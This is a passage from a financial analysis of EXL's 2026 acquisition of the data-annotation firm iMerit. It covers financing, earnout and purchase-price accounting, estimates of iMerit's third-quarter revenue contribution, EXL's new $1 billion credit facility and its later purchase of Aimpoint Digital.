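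EXL's main source of funds was a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. EXL had used $290 million of its $500 million limit, up from $205 million six months earlier, partly because it had borrowed to buy back shares. Drawing another $170 million would have left only about $39 million unused and, at 5% interest, cost $8.5 million a year.

EXL could afford the debt. Paying the upfront price would raise its net debt to about $267 million, roughly half its annual adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, excluding items such as stock compensation). The timing was more awkward because the credit facility and a separate $91 million loan were both due on 18 April 2027, less than nine months after closing. EXL was already arranging a replacement, which it expected to complete by the end of September.

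The later payments will need more cash. In the first half of 2026, EXL's operations brought in $90 million in cash, and it spent $27 million of that on equipment and other long-term assets, leaving $63 million. At this rate, EXL would take a little over 13 months to accumulate $140 million. But it spent almost three times that $63 million on its own shares over the same six months, so if iMerit meets all its targets, EXL will have to buy back fewer shares or borrow more.

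## What happened after the deal closed, August to December 2026

EXL took ownership of iMerit on 31 July 2026, so its third-quarter results, which run to 30 September, include two months of iMerit's business. Two months is enough to roughly check the July forecast, but too short to judge the purchase.

### iMerit's place inside EXL

When EXL announced the completion on 3 August, it made Basu an executive vice president and head of iMerit, and gave her a seat on its executive committee. Her title suggests that EXL meant to run iMerit as a separate unit, at least at first. An earnout based on iMerit's revenue and profit needs separate accounts for iMerit, and an AI lab worried about its secrets would also prefer a separate organisation. On the committee, Basu can argue directly with the heads of other divisions when they want iMerit's physicians for their own projects. If she has a share in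 the earnout, as a founder probably would, she also has a personal interest in how EXL credits that work.

iMerit kept its name. EXL's announcement described the two companies in separate paragraphs, and in September iMerit published its case study on clinical trials under its own brand. AI labs already know iMerit, while EXL had never sold to them, so there was little reason to change the name quickly.

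The announcement makes the integration sound further along than it can have been. EXL claimed that the completion "establishes an end-to-end AI platform for enterprises", but closing the deal didn't by itself connect the two companies' software. Elsewhere the executives were more careful. Kapoor said EXL was "well positioned" to help clients build and fine-tune AI, and Basu spoke of "the opportunity" to combine the two companies' work. By then EXL had bought an operating business and appointed Basu. The joint products and extra sales were still aims, and only the two companies had vouched for them. A good sign of progress would be an existing EXL client that starts paying iMerit to test the client's models, preferably with figures for how much the models improved.

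### How the purchase enters EXL's accounts

EXL has to divide the price of iMerit among the things it bought. It first estimates what the earnout was worth on the closing date and adds this to the upfront payment. It then values everything it can identify, including iMerit's customer relationships and the Ango Hub software. The remainder is goodwill, which covers things a buyer can't list separately under accounting rules, such as a trained workforce and the hope of extra sales.

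The real amounts belong in EXL's Form 10-Q for the third quarter, which contains its first balance sheet after the closing. The table shows how the entries fit together. Apart from the upfront payment, its figures are invented, and it leaves out taxes and closing adjustments:

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upfront payment | $170 million |
| Estimated value of the earnout | $50 million |
| **Price to divide** | **$220 million** |
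| Cash, unpaid customer bills and equipment, less debts | $10 million |
| Customer relationships | $50 million |
| Technology, mainly Ango Hub | $25 million |
| **Goodwill (the remainder)** | **$135 million** |

On 30 June, EXL had $418.7 million of goodwill and $29.7 million of other intangible assets (EXL, 2026). Adding the amounts in the table would increase its goodwill by about a third and make its other intangible assets three and a half times as large.

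How EXL divides the price also affects its later profits. It has to write off the customer relationships and the technology over their expected lives, which is called amortization. If the customer relationships last ten years and the technology five, each costs $5 million a year, or $10 million together. At the 5% margin estimated earlier, iMerit would earn $3.6 million a year before this cost, so it would show a loss in EXL's reported accounts. Adjusted EPS excludes amortization. EXL has to test goodwill at least once a year, rather than write it off on a schedule, and record a loss if the business is worth less than its value in EXL's accounts.

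The lifetimes are worth looking up as well as the amounts, because an estimate of only four or five years for iMerit's customer relationships would mean that EXL takes seriously the risk of labs switching suppliers.

The earnout estimate is the best indication of how likely EXL thinks payment is, but the same estimate can reflect different expectations. If the maximum earnout is $100 million and EXL values it at $50 million, EXL may think it is equally likely to pay the full amount or nothing, or it may be almost certain of paying half. The estimate also depends on when payment is due, because at a discount rate of 8%, a payment of $50 million in two years is worth about $43 million today.

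The estimate also has to be compared with the maximum earnout alone, excluding any retention pay. If retention pay made up $40 million of the $140 million, an estimate of $50 million would be 50% of the maximum earnout. Dividing it by the full $140 million would give 36% and understate EXL's confidence.

EXL has up to a year to correct its first estimates if it learns more about conditions at closing. Changes in the earnout estimate that result from iMerit's later performance don't count as corrections.

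### How much of the growth came from iMerit

EXL's third-quarter revenue was $633.96 million, according to Trader-Zeitung's *KI-Sparte zündet* (2026). That was 19.7% more than the $529.6 million EXL (2025) had reported a year earlier.

The simpler estimate uses EXL's July forecast of $28 million to $32 million in revenue from iMerit over five months. Two months at that rate come to about $11 million to $13 million, or 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points of the growth. This assumes that revenue arrives evenly, and it relies on the forecast rather than iMerit's actual sales.

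The other calculation uses actual results. Kapoor said data and AI-led revenue had grown 36% as reported and 31% organically, according to FinancialContent's *EXL (NASDAQ:EXLS) delivers strong Q3 2026 numbers, full-year outlook slightly exceeds expectations* (2026). Quartr's *Exlservice (EXLS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts this category at 56.4% of revenue a year earlier, or about $299 million. The five-point gap between the growth rates is therefore worth about $15 million. Because Kapoor rounded both rates, the true gap could be from four to six points, or $12 million to $18 million.

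This second estimate assumes that EXL counts all of iMerit's revenue as data and AI-led, and that the organic figure excludes only iMerit's revenue. In its July forecast, EXL also excluded exchange-rate movements from organic growth. If it did the same here, part of the $15 million may come from changes in exchange rates.

The two ranges overlap at $12 million to $13 million, so iMerit may have just met the forecast. It may also have done much better, since $15 million in two months is an annual rate of $90 million, about 50% more than its revenue of $59 million in the year to March. A large project in August and September could also explain that figure. If iMerit did bring in $15 million, it could reach EXL's forecast with another $13 million to $17 million in the fourth quarter, which would mean lower monthly sales than in August and September.

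With the $15 million estimate, the quarter looks like this:

| Estimated revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and AI-led revenue without iMerit | $299 million | $391 million | 31% |
| iMerit | none | $15 million | n/a |
| Digital operations | $231 million | $228 million | −1% |
| **Total** | **$530 million** | **$634 million** | **20%** |

Without iMerit, EXL grew about 17%, slightly faster than the 16% of the second quarter. Reported growth in data and AI-led revenue rose from 30% to 36% in one quarter, but most of that increase came from the acquisition, as organic growth rose only to 31%. Digital operations shrank again, which suggests that EXL was still moving existing work into the AI category.

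Kapoor's statement that every segment grew more than 15% organically is better evidence of EXL's progress. The segments are industry groups such as insurance and healthcare, so relabelling a claims process as AI work doesn't change their growth figures. In July, Grossman had pointed out that EXL's forecast implied slower growth in the second half, but growth was faster in the third quarter, at least.

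EXL's revenue also seems to be growing faster than its headcount. It had 63,636 employees in the third quarter of 2025 and about 68,000 when it announced in August that the deal had closed, an increase of 7%. Organic revenue grew about 17%, so revenue per employee rose by roughly 9%. AI could explain this, but so could higher prices or a shift towards better-paid work. The 68,000 probably doesn't include iMerit's staff of about 5,000. If it does, revenue per employee rose by more than 9%.

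### Profit, the new forecast and the share price

Adjusted EPS rose 29%, from $0.48 to $0.62. Analysts had expected $0.56. iMerit can't have had much effect on the result. With a 5% margin and interest on a loan for the whole upfront price, it would have lowered the quarter's EPS by less than half a cent.

The increase in adjusted EPS is surprising because, according to FinancialContent, EXL's adjusted operating margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 18%. These margins imply that operating profit rose about 12%, much less than adjusted EPS. Adding $15 million of revenue at a 5% margin would lower the company's margin by only about a third of a point, so most of the decline came from elsewhere in the company.

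Share buybacks explain part of the difference. EXL had about 162 million shares in the third quarter of 2025, judging by its net income of $58.2 million and reported earnings of $0.36 a share, and about 154 million by mid-2026. Spreading the same profit over fewer shares added about three cents to the $0.62. The rest probably came from items such as tax, interest and currency gains, unless FinancialContent calculates the margin differently from EXL.

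EXL then raised its 2026 forecast. The midpoint for revenue rose from $2.40 billion to $2.44 billion, and the midpoint for adjusted EPS rose 3.5% to $2.35. Trader-Zeitung gives $2.44 billion as the top of the revenue range, so the exact midpoint must be slightly lower, at about $2.436 billion, or roughly $34 million more than in July. Third-quarter revenue beat analysts' expectations by a smaller amount, almost $20 million, so EXL probably also expects a better fourth quarter than it did in July.

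Analysts expected revenue to grow 12.3% over the following 12 months. Some of that growth would come from the acquisition, because the period would include twelve months of iMerit's revenue, up from two in the previous year. If iMerit brings in $72 million a year, the ten additional months would add about 2.6 percentage points. Their forecast therefore implied organic growth of a little under 10%, well below the third-quarter rate.

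The shares had recovered by then. FinancialContent put EXL's market value at $6.33 billion on 27 October, or about $41 a share, up from $26 in late June. That gain was worth about $2.4 billion, nearly eight times the most that EXL could pay for iMerit. But the shares had been down 36.9% for the year in June, so the rise to $41 only brought them back to where they had started the year. *ExlService Holdings* (2026), on the German financial site Finanzen.net, reports that they were close to a new high for the year on 25 November and credits strong results, the higher forecast and companies' demand for AI. Investors had evidently become less worried that AI would replace outsourcing.

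### The $1 billion credit facility

In August EXL also solved its most immediate financing problem. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the law firm that advised it, announced on 25 August that EXL had closed a $1 billion senior secured credit facility, up from a previous limit of $600 million. "Senior secured" means the lenders have a claim on EXL's assets and have priority over its other creditors. The old limit probably combined the revolving facility and the separate loan that were due in April 2027.

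The new limit is far more than EXL needed for iMerit. If EXL moved its June debt of $381 million to the new facility and borrowed the whole upfront price, it would use $551 million and have about $449 million left, compared with about $39 million under the old revolving facility. If it also borrowed the full $140 million for iMerit's sellers and employees, it could still borrow another $309 million to make acquisitions or buy back its own shares.

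EXL pays interest mainly on what it borrows, which may be less than the $1 billion limit. If it borrowed the full amount, interest at 5% would cost $50 million a year. The debt would be a little under twice its annual adjusted EBITDA, which would be $540 million at the third quarter's rate of $135 million. A company with steady clients could carry that debt, but suddenly losing outsourcing work to AI would make it much harder.

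Troutman Pepper Locke says the facility also has more flexible covenants, the conditions a borrower has to meet. A typical covenant limits debt to a multiple of profit. This can hamper a company that buys businesses like iMerit, because it takes on the debt immediately but any profit takes years to arrive. EXL's choice of a larger facility with looser covenants suggests it was planning more acquisitions.

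### Aimpoint Digital

About ten weeks later, on 6 November, Odisha Diary carried EXL's announcement that it was acquiring another company, the data and AI consultancy Aimpoint Digital. Aimpoint specialises in forward-deployed engineering, in which engineers work alongside a client's staff until an AI system is in daily use. It has expertise in the platforms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and of Databricks and Snowflake, whose software stores and processes companies' data. EXL had worked with Databricks on EXLdata.ai in 2025.

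The businesses could work together on a case like the burst-hose claim. Aimpoint's engineers would connect an insurer's policy records to an agent that runs on Claude. iMerit's specialists would write the rubric and measure how often the agent gets the payout wrong, and EXL's claims handlers would take over the cases the agent couldn't settle. Buying all of this from one company would be convenient for an insurer, but the insurer would then depend on EXL to report the faults in EXL's own work.

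In August EXL said iMerit would help businesses move faster from pilot projects to full use of AI, and in November it gave much the same reason for buying Aimpoint. Kapoor had told analysts in July that clients found AI hard to adopt. EXL therefore seems to regard slow adoption as the main limit on its AI sales, and to be buying companies whose staff can help clients with it. If so, iMerit's testing work for ordinary businesses may matter more to EXL in the long run than its contracts with AI labs, even though EXL put the labs first in June.

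Aimpoint slightly complicates iMerit's relationship with the AI labs. iMerit may learn the weaknesses of several competing labs' unreleased models, while Aimpoint's engineers build on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic's rivals could reasonably ask EXL to keep the two groups apart. An insurer that pays iMerit to compare models should also ask whether EXL would earn more from one of them.

The Aimpoint purchase will also make iMerit's progress harder to follow. In the third quarter, outsiders could estimate iMerit's revenue from the gap between EXL's reported and organic growth because EXL had made no other recent acquisition of any known size. Once Aimpoint's revenue enters the accounts, that gap will reflect both companies, and outsiders will need separate figures from EXL to tell how much iMerit is growing.
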